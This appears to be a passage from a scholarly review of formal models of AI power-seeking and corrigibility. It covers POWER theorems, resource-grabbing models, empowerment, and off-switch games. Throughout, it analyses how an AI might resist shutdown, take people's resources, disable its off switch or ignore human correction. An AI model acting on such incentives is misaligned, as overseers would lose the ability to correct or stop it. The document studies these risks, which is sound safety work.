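Turner and colleagues leave partial observability, where an agent sees only part of the world's state, to future work. But they give an example of an agent that doesn't know where its actions lead. It can go left or right. On the left, half of its actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one of an astronomically large number of actions leads to a third end state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. If the agent explores at random, it will soon learn how to reach both end states on the left, but almost certainly only one of the three on the right.

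With the same random rewards as before, the ordinary formula gives the right side a POWER of 3/4 and the left side 2/3. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER that counts only what the agent knows how to do, and under it the right side falls to 1/2, below the left. They compare the ordinary measure to crediting someone with the power to win the lottery because one of the tickets on sale is the winner.

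As the agent learns, its power at the starting point rises from 1/2, when it acts at random, to 3/4, when it can reach three end states, and to 5/6, when it can reach all five. An agent that doesn't know its world therefore has a strong reason to investigate it. Until then, it may prefer a place with fewer options that it understands to one with more options that it can't use.

Turner also argues that researchers don't need to know which decision process describes the real world, because if a single state represents shutdown, avoiding it would serve most goals in any reasonable model. This may well be right, but it again concerns observers' uncertainty.

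### Resources and rivals

In a Markov decision process, the state of the world is usually a single object without parts. In a review of Turner's essay, John Wentworth objected that this makes it hard to discuss resources or agents competing for them. He compared the world to a strategy game in which players can build or destroy nearly everything, given time. The distant future of the game depends mainly on a few stocks of resources, so players who want to influence it compete for those stocks. Turner replied that Wentworth was right.

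The earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares does include resources. It divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent distributes resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total utility.

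Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts in and at some point yields something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later produce more than that. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it carry out a better plan elsewhere than it could without the region's resources. They prove that every optimal plan then takes resources from the region. The result also holds if the agent cares about the region a little. For example, if the region's best state is worth 5 more to the agent than its worst, and the extra resources would gain it 8 elsewhere, it will still take them.

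In their illustration, the agent scores points for each bit that is 1 rather than 0. It can burn a bit to get one unit of energy, and spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. If a 1 is worth 1 point in the region where people live and 3 points elsewhere, the agent gains 2 points by burning a 1 in the human region and using the energy to make a 1 somewhere else. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region a large weight, so that resources would flow into it. But the agent would then turn the region's bits into 1s and burn nearly all the bits elsewhere, which suits the people in the region only if they want 1s.

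Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider the suggestion that a powerful AI would leave Earth alone because space contains far more energy. They point out that the AI could take both. Anyone making this argument would have to show that Earth's resources were not worth taking.

None of this depends on poor foresight. Each action in the model has a single, definite effect, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the agent is more or less omniscient. The agent also never loses by having more resources, because the model leaves out upkeep and the suspicion that a stockpile might arouse. The model can include other agents only if the agent can predict what they will do.

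Other researchers have calculated POWER for agents that move around small grids. A short-sighted agent has high POWER at every local junction, while a far-sighted agent has it mainly in a few central squares from which it can quickly reach the whole grid. They then added a second agent, so that one represented a human and the other a more capable AI. Even when the two agents' final goals did not conflict, on average they competed for useful positions. These calculations support Wentworth's picture of rivalry over a few important things. But the grids were small and the AI was dominant by design, so it isn't clear how often such competition would arise in an economy where both sides could trade.

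Also, having more options does not always mean having more power when other people are involved. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price for a car between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise never to pay more than $5,000, the buyer has fewer options, but the seller's best response is to accept $5,000.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues' theorems describe agents that always act optimally, which trained AI systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop this assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They require only that a decision-making procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to others. The settings might be a reward function or just a number.

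Turner and Tadepalli's main example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified so that the player ends up with a ghost (and dies), a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that maximizes value dies in two of the six possible orders. Another agent reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. A third ignores its settings, picks an outcome at random and survives two times in three. Their result covers all three agents, but not one that always goes to the ghost, because no setting can send that agent elsewhere.

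They also prove a stronger result. If every setting that leads to death corresponds to n different settings that lead to survival, and no two death settings share any of these, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent's first action can be down, left, right, up or jump. If the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions lead it to pick an action other than down as lead it to pick down.

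This result is much more general and covers agents with no knowledge of their environment. But it can't show that ignorance gives an agent a motive to seek power, because an agent that picks at random, with no motives, also "tends to seek power" in this sense. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks.

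Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, because developers don't pick goals at random. For example, an agent trained in the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end might have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end of the level, since both goals fit its training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent runs past it to the end of the level.

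The trained agent then faces a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Training gives no information about the rewards of the states it can now reach, so any rearrangement of those rewards still fits the training. An agent that shuts down gets the reward for shutdown once, while an agent that carries on can return to some states again and again. If there are n states it can return to and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour carrying on. That is at least 75% for three states and 99% for 99 states.

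Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent learns a goal, and every goal that fits its training is equally likely. Rewards are never negative, so an agent that avoids shutdown can't keep collecting penalties. None of the states from training can be reached from the new situation. The assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely is probably the weakest. A system that has accepted shutdown in thousands of training tasks may well have learned to accept it in new ones, even though a goal that reverses this behaviour in new situations would fit its training equally well.

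In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. In May 2023 he added a note to his 2019 essay, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He now thought the essay gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward. During training, reward changes a network so that it is more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. The trained network doesn't necessarily pursue reward, or the goal that the reward function describes.

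The prediction and the note are compatible, because most objectives might favour a takeover if an AI fully optimized them, while training might rarely produce an AI that fully optimizes anything. In the note, Turner recommends his work with Tadepalli as a more realistic treatment of reward. But applying that work to a real system requires evidence about how the system's behaviour changes with its training, which a proof can't provide.

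### Thorstad's objections

In the 2024 paper, Thorstad raises five objections to the idea that the theorems show AI systems would permanently disempower humanity. His 2026 paper keeps two of them, which he calls premise shifting and threat durability, and replaces the other three with an objection about what we can infer from rearranged rewards.

Thorstad uses "premise shifting" to mean that the theorems prove something other than what the argument needs. Turner and colleagues show that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include saving the whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. The best reply is that Benson-Tilsen and Soares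 model an agent that takes other people's resources, and that an AI that resists shutdown has already reduced human control. That is enough to support premise 5, but falls far short of showing permanent disempowerment.

The "wise fool" objection is that the theorems describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against it. Turner's thesis has a good answer to part of this. An AI may fully understand what people want and still not do it, if its objective gives their wants no weight. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but says someone has to argue that the motivation will be missing.

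Thorstad's third objection, designer neutrality, is that the theorems leave out the people who build AI systems and try to give them good goals. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers do this, but suspect good goals may be hard to specify. Krakovna and Kramar go further by letting training rule out some goals, although they assume training does not affect rewards in new situations.

Threat durability concerns whether there is an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and the only alternatives are A, B and C, then 97% of randomly drawn reward functions would lead a patient agent to enter Dreamland. Either this would work, and the danger is easy to remove, or a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much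 the same and give them similar values. In the second case, we can infer little about the agent's choice from the number of states on each side, and the same is true of ordinary shutdown.

This is the most damaging objection to the counting argument. A defender can reply that real goals usually concern things in the outside world, such as paperclips or proofs, and that an AI achieves few of them by counting sheep or being switched off. That is a good reason to expect many AI systems to avoid both, but it is essentially Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and doesn't need the theorems.

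Thorstad's last objection in 2024, amorality, is that the theorems consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation. In 2026 he develops this into the objection about rearranged rewards. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In three quarters of the rearrangements of these numbers, a crime has the highest value. But this doesn't make him likely to commit one, and adding more crimes wouldn't either.

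*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to think AI systems might be different. If a system with bad goals expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, it will behave well during training and earn high rewards, and training will then reinforce the bad goals. The theorems don't provide a mechanism like this, linking good behaviour to bad goals. Whether it happens is an empirical question about training that counting reward functions can't answer.

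## Whether chance strengthens or weakens the preference for more choices

An agent with three options usually does better than an agent with one. But if each option is a gamble and the agent has to choose before it learns how any of them will turn out, the extra options may be worth little. As with option value, much depends on what the agent learns before it chooses.

### An agent with random desires

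In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose final goals, or desires, are completely unknown to us. He gives each possible outcome a random number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. Each number is drawn independently, with the same average for every outcome and an equal chance of falling a given distance above or below that average. The agent knows its own desires and picks the act with the highest expected utility.

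The random numbers represent an observer's ignorance, and the probabilities the agent uses to evaluate its actions represent the agent's own ignorance. Because the model includes both, it is a better test of premise 2 than a theorem based only on counting goals.

Gallow proves that if the agent has just two acts to choose from in a one-off decision, each is equally likely to be the better one, however risky it is. With three or more acts, risk makes a difference. Suppose the numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. If an act leads to outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its expected utility weights each outcome's number by its probability. Multiplying a random number by p multiplies its variance, the square of the standard deviation, by p². The variances of independent numbers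 add up, so the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is

σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …).

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ for an act with one certain outcome, about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two outcomes, and 0.5σ for a gamble over four equally likely ones. An agent with random desires will probably like some of the four outcomes and dislike others, so their average utility tends to be middling.

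A gamble averages over several outcomes, so its value tends to be middling, and a middling act is seldom the best or worst available. For example, if one act has a certain outcome and two others are gambles over four outcomes each, the certain act is best for about 40% of possible desires and each gamble for about 30%. The agent is therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, even though it doesn't dislike risk. But Gallow proves that when there are three acts, even the riskiest has at least a 25% chance of being best.

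These results assume that different acts lead to different outcomes. Gallow defends this assumption by pointing out that an agent may care how it gets something as well as what it gets. For example, an AI that wants to calculate pi might not want to interrupt its work to seize more computers. If an agent cared only about the end result, and could get any result for certain, a blind gamble over the same results could never beat its best certain act.

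### One sure outcome or a choice of three

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices later. An example, which he does not give, sets this bias against the bias towards certainty. An agent can take one certain outcome or go to a place where it will choose one of three others. If those three are also certain, it will go there for 75% of possible desires, as in the earlier choice between shutdown and the junction.

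Now suppose that each of the three is a gamble over n equally likely outcomes, all of them different. If the agent has to choose among the gambles blindly, the probability that it gives up the sure outcome is

7/8 − (3/4π) × arcsin(n/(n + 1)),

with the angle in radians. If it instead learns the result of every gamble before it chooses, the probability goes up.

| Possible outcomes of each gamble | Agent chooses blindly | Agent learns the results first |
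|---|---|---|
| 1 (no chance involved) | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 65% | 79% |
| 16 | 58% | 80% |
| Very many | 50% | 80% |

In the blind case, the three gambles become more alike as n grows, because each averages over more outcomes. Eventually each gamble is worth about as much as the average outcome, and the sure outcome is better than that half the time. An agent that learns the results before choosing can still pick the best of the three, which is worth 0.85σ more than the average outcome. When the gambles have very many possible results, this is true for practically any desires. The agent then keeps the sure outcome only if it is at least 0.85σ above average, as it is for about 20% of desires.

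But in an unpredictable world, the single outcome would probably be uncertain too. If it is also a gamble over four outcomes, the agent chooses the three blind gambles for 75% of desires, just as it did when nothing was uncertain. However, the choice is worth less. On average, the best of three sure outcomes is worth 0.85σ more than a single one, but the best of three blind gambles is worth only 0.42σ more than a single gamble. The agent would therefore give up only about half as much to get the extra options.

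If the agent learns the results of the three gambles before choosing, it prefers them to the single gamble for about 92% of desires, and this share rises towards 100% as the number of possible results grows. This is the model's best support for premise 2. When everything is unpredictable but the agent will see how things turn out before it commits, it will prefer the position with more choices for almost any goal.

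A blind gamble loses its appeal only if the agent values its possible outcomes differently. If all four outcomes contain the same number of paperclips, an AI that only wants paperclips loses nothing by not knowing which it will get. Most of the details that make the future unpredictable probably don't matter for real goals, so for many agents chance may weaken the preference for more choices less than it does in the table.

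### Waiting for a prize and playing Russian roulette

In Gallow's game "Take or Wait", the agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, the first is the best for only one in ten possible desires, so an agent with any of the other desires will wait on the first day. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should settle on a plan and stick to it, or work backward from what it expects to want later. Gallow finds a bias towards waiting on both views.

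The prizes in this game are certain. To show what happens when they are not, Gallow gives the agent a choice between a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. The agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. When it can play only once, it is equally likely to choose either. If it can play a second round after surviving the first, it plays the first for about 64% of desires.

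Gallow concludes that a bias towards choices that might lead to more choices is not a bias towards staying alive. The example works because the model assigns death as high an average value as any other outcome. This assumption seems wrong for most goals that concern the outside world. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi can't calculate any more once it is dead. The example still shows that an agent may risk its survival to get more options.

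Gallow is also unsure that either bias would lead an AI to eliminate people. Such a plan might leave the AI with fewer choices, and it could leave a great deal to chance by depending heavily on how people responded.

### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow uses the example of a billion dollars to show that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. The money might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. He accepts that power is useful to have if we define it as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up. But nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect birthday candles, which are useful in the same sense if one gives up nothing to have them.

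Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires. He is only partly right, because how much an AI minds spending a year on an attempt depends on what it wants, but how long the attempt takes and how likely it is to fail depend largely on its abilities. A more capable AI could need less time and be less likely to fail, whatever its goals.

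### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney's definition of power takes chance into account. He uses "lottery" to mean a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's power in a given position is the set of lotteries it can bring about through its choice of strategy. More power means a larger set, and he gives four definitions of "larger".

Like Gallow, he draws the agent's goals at random, but he assumes less about them. He assumes that no outcome is special in advance, that no pattern of values is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything. The values do not have to be independent or follow a bell curve.

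| Definition | Position 1 gives more power than position 2 if | How likely a random agent is to choose position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that position 2 offers, and others | More likely than not |
| Interiority | It offers all those lotteries and slight changes to them in every direction | Certain (probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | At least 50% |
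| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | More likely than not |

Suppose an agent can aim for any of three outcomes, and gets the one it aims for 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. Then its equipment deteriorates, and the figures become 50% and 25%. It still has three options, but it has lost power in the sense of interiority. With the good equipment it could have reproduced the worse odds by sometimes aiming at random, but with the bad equipment it can't reproduce the better ones. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes would prefer the good equipment. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may increase an agent's power in this way, by making it more likely to succeed at whatever it tries.

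Information works similarly. If a prize is in one of two boxes and the agent has no idea which, every strategy gives it a 50% chance of the prize. If it can look inside first, it can give itself any chance from 0% to 100%. This gain in power comes from looking, not from its earlier ignorance. Tarsney shows that free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to the agent, for the same reason that option value is never negative.

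Tarsney's account also supports survival, unlike the Russian roulette example. An agent that stays alive can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly the same lottery as being dead, but it can also choose to do other things. Gallow treats being dead and being alive but idle as unrelated outcomes. Tarsney's assumption is more realistic for an AI that cares about the outside world.

An extra option does not always make a position more attractive to a random agent. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives the agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with respective chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the upward lottery with A and B swapped, so going down offers more power in the sense of permuted inclusion. But the agent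 is equally likely to go up or down, because it goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. The second lottery doesn't change these odds because it helps only agents that would have gone down without it.

### Why no ranking covers every case

Most real decisions open some possibilities and close others, so perhaps none of the four definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can fix this, at least without knowing more about the agent's goals. His proof compares two positions with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

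Suppose an agent is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It can rule out the bad outcome from the first position, so that position is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. A random agent will therefore almost certainly choose the first position if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please. Any fixed ranking that puts one position above the other will sometimes be wrong.

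The same uncertainty about dangers could lead an AI to take precautions or to take control, depending on how many possible futures it considers acceptable. An AI that thinks most futures are fine would mainly want protection against the few bad ones, which might mean backups and good relations with its operators. An AI that thinks nearly all futures are worthless would want the power to bring about the rare good one.

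Tarsney thinks his results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no position can be worth more to it than absolute power. Nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. An agent might therefore give up a lot or take large risks to get such power, unless the agent already expected to do well without it. But he thinks the results may be of fairly little use for predicting what future AIs will do if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything.

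Unpredictability therefore counts against the argument's most dangerous case. Absolute power requires an agent to be sure of getting what it aims for, and the more chance affects the world, the less sure any agent can be. The critics' point about chaos is relevant here, but less so for an agent that can correct its course as it goes, as a good pinball player does. Such an agent might control the outcomes it cares about without controlling every detail.

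Power in this sense also doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping someone else suggested, so everyone has absolute power over the pizza. He expects that one agent's power will come at least partly at the expense of others when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the question for later work.

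### Control measured in bits

Researchers in robotics and artificial life have measured control without reference to goals. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity that could explain why a bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from high status and a person from money in the bank. Sugar, status and money all provide more options. Counting the available actions isn't enough to measure this, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results.

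Their measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information an agent could send from its actions to its own later observations. If A is the agent's action and S is what it observes afterwards,

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S|A)],

where "max" means choosing the mix of actions that makes the difference largest. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high if the agent can make many different things happen. The second is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the action is known, so it measures noise, and it is subtracted in full.

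Without noise, the second term is zero, and empowerment depends only on how many distinguishable results the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, describe an agent that can take five steps in a maze of 100 squares. Its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst square, where it can reach about 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best, where it can reach about 46.

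*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that an agent that can move reliably in four directions has 2 bits of empowerment. If each move instead succeeds only 70% of the time, and sends the agent in each of the other three directions 10% of the time, the noise reduces empowerment by 1.36 bits, to 0.64. A reliable choice between two directions gives 1 bit, so the agent would have more control with two reliable moves than with these four unreliable ones. If every move sends it in a random direction, its empowerment is zero.

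In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) calculated empowerment in 50,000 randomly generated situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Perfect control would have given 2.32 bits, but the average was 0.585, so noise removed about three quarters of the control possible with five outcomes. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) simulated an agent in a ring-shaped world and found that empowerment collapsed when noise rose and repairs required more resources, and grew when the agent had skills that reduced the noise.

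The effect of chance also depends on whether the agent can observe its circumstances. Suppose an agent has a left button and a right button, and their functions are swapped at random half the time. If it can't tell when they are swapped, each button is equally likely to produce either result, and the agent's empowerment is zero. If a light shows when they are swapped, its empowerment is 1 bit, even though the swaps are just as frequent and unpredictable. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, state that, in general, observing the circumstances never reduces empowerment.

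Empowerment ignores goals, so it can be high even when the agent controls nothing it wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot assistant that can either give a person control of seven switches with no bearing on the person's goals, or let the person reach any one of four goals. Over three steps, the switches provide 9 bits of empowerment and the useful help only 3.7, but a person with any of the four goals would choose the help.

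At the other extreme, an agent that can reach every state from anywhere has the same empowerment everywhere, so it has no reason to prefer one position to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

An agent can increase its empowerment by going where its actions have more reliable effects, as Klyubin and colleagues note, or by improving its sensors and its means of acting. It might also make its surroundings more predictable. An AI could do this harmlessly, for example by replacing a faulty power supply. But if people are the main reason its plans fail, it could also benefit from limiting what they can do.

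## An AI that is unsure of its own goals

In most of the models so far, the agent knows its goal and is unsure only about the world. An AI that is also unsure of its goal could keep its options open until it finds out, or defer to people. Which makes more sense depends mostly on who will know the goal when the time comes to choose.

### Choosing a menu before knowing your tastes

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analysed people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. For people who know their tastes, a menu is worth only as much as its best item. Kreps studied people who never rank a menu below a part of itself, and who sometimes rank two menus combined above either one alone. He proved that, given one further consistency condition, they choose as if they didn't yet know their own tastes and valued each menu at

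E[max U(x)],

where U is the person's uncertain future taste and "max" means picking the best item x on the menu once the taste is known. This is the first term of Fisher's formula for option value, with tastes in place of facts about the world.

For example, a diner who books a table today is equally likely to want meat or fish tomorrow. If the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4, a restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. Similarly, an AI that will learn next week whether its job is to prove theorems or design proteins has reason to prefer general-purpose computers to equipment that suits only one job.

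Kreps later reinterpreted his result as a model of unforeseen contingencies, events that people can't list in advance. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) develops this reading. Its agent acts as if it had coherent beliefs about which preferences it might have later, and an observer could essentially infer those possible preferences from the agent's choices among menus. An AI could therefore value flexibility without being able to list the events it is preparing for.

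All this assumes that the agent accepts its future tastes as its own. That is reasonable if people will clarify its goal, but not if they will replace it. Suppose an AI that values only paperclips has enough steel to make 60 boxes now, or 100 if it waits for a better machine. If there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it to making staples before the machine arrives, waiting yields only 50 boxes of paperclips on average, so it should use the steel now. It might also try to stop the switch, and Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires even among agents with random goals. Dekel and colleagues allow for agents that prefer a smaller menu in some circumstances, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts.

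### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that being unsure of its goal can give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot wants whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

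Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and never makes a mistake, they let the robot act only in the good case, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The gain of 4 over acting at once is an option value of the kind Arrow and Fisher described, because deferring brings in information before anyone commits to the action.

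If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The robot's best guess is that the action is good, and that guess is wrong 40% of the time, so the robot should defer as long as the person is wrong less often. As the robot grows more confident, it has less to gain from deferring and should tolerate fewer mistakes from the person.

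| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This result requires the robot to be uncertain about its goal and to regard the person's decision as evidence about what is good for the person. If nobody could tell the robot anything more about its goal, it would treat the action as worth 2 and go ahead. It would also go ahead if lightning triggered the switch half the time, whatever the action was worth, because waiting would then be worth only 1.

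Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to defer, measured against its best alternative, is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement, which is larger when the robot is less sure. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool knows quite well what to do, and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

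Developers can't solve the problem by making robots extremely unsure. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A robot with too much doubt is easy to correct but often proposes the wrong action, and it loses more value when it has more actions to choose from.

Kreps's diner and the deferring robot both benefit from information that arrives before the choice. The diner will learn her own tastes and then order for herself, while the robot depends on someone else who already knows the answer. If the robot could get that answer and still make the choice itself, it would be in the diner's position.

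### When the AI can listen and still refuse

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. The limit is so low because a mistaken refusal loses 45 on average, while a mistaken approval loses only 5.

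Neth points out that deferring is different from learning. In the earlier example, deferring to a person who errs 45% of the time is worth 1.5. Listening to the person and then choosing freely is worth 2, because the robot would go ahead whatever the person said. An AI can therefore welcome information about its goal and still ignore the people who provide it. It might not welcome the information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will interpret evidence correctly.

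Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal, and that an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn more and then decide. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, but the robot could study people's behaviour for a month and then err only 5% of the time. Deferring is worth 5, while disabling the switch and studying is worth 5.5 if neither step has any drawbacks. Like Kreps's diner, the robot prefers to have more options, and here it keeps them by staying switched on.

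Once an AI has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, and an AI that foresees this may resist shutdown well before then. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. People seem to lose nothing when an AI acts on preferences it has learned correctly, as one reply points out, but they want an off switch mainly in case it has learned the wrong thing.

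### When the AI's model of people is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming mistake can make a machine ignore what a person tells it. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine is still unsure of θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases overall, or 2.5 on average, while the person can never gain more than 2.

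An off switch doesn't help if the faulty machine can decide whether to obey it. If programmers hard-wire obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But a machine that can bypass the point where the person can stop it will do so. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove or avoid. Carey thinks this is feasible but doesn't supply a design.

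A person may be unable to correct a robot even when nobody has made a programming error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. For shape A, the person's next block must go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. A robot that assumes the person acts as if working alone treats a block at the side as only weak evidence for A, and a block on top as evidence for B. If it starts out 70% sure of B, a block at the side raises its belief in A from 30% to 46%, and it still builds B. If it starts out more than two thirds sure of B, no block the person places will get A built.

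Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have put the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A, however sure it was of B. The result covers tasks where one move can show which goal the person has. It also requires the true goal to be on the robot's list of possible goals, and Carey's faulty machine would not have it there.

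Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe another way an AI can misjudge people. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better. People who can't compare the answers but have to pick one may choose differently each time, which makes them look unreliable and so less worth deferring to. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people leave options unranked. They also prove that when people do make mistakes, an AI will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want.

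### Knowing something the person doesn't

An AI may have a reason not to defer to a person even when it shares the person's goal and the person never reasons badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with some code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely.

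| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. This plan is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the plan is worth 7/4. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision, and the plan would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing a limited amount of communication, or giving the user more information, can make the best plan less deferential.

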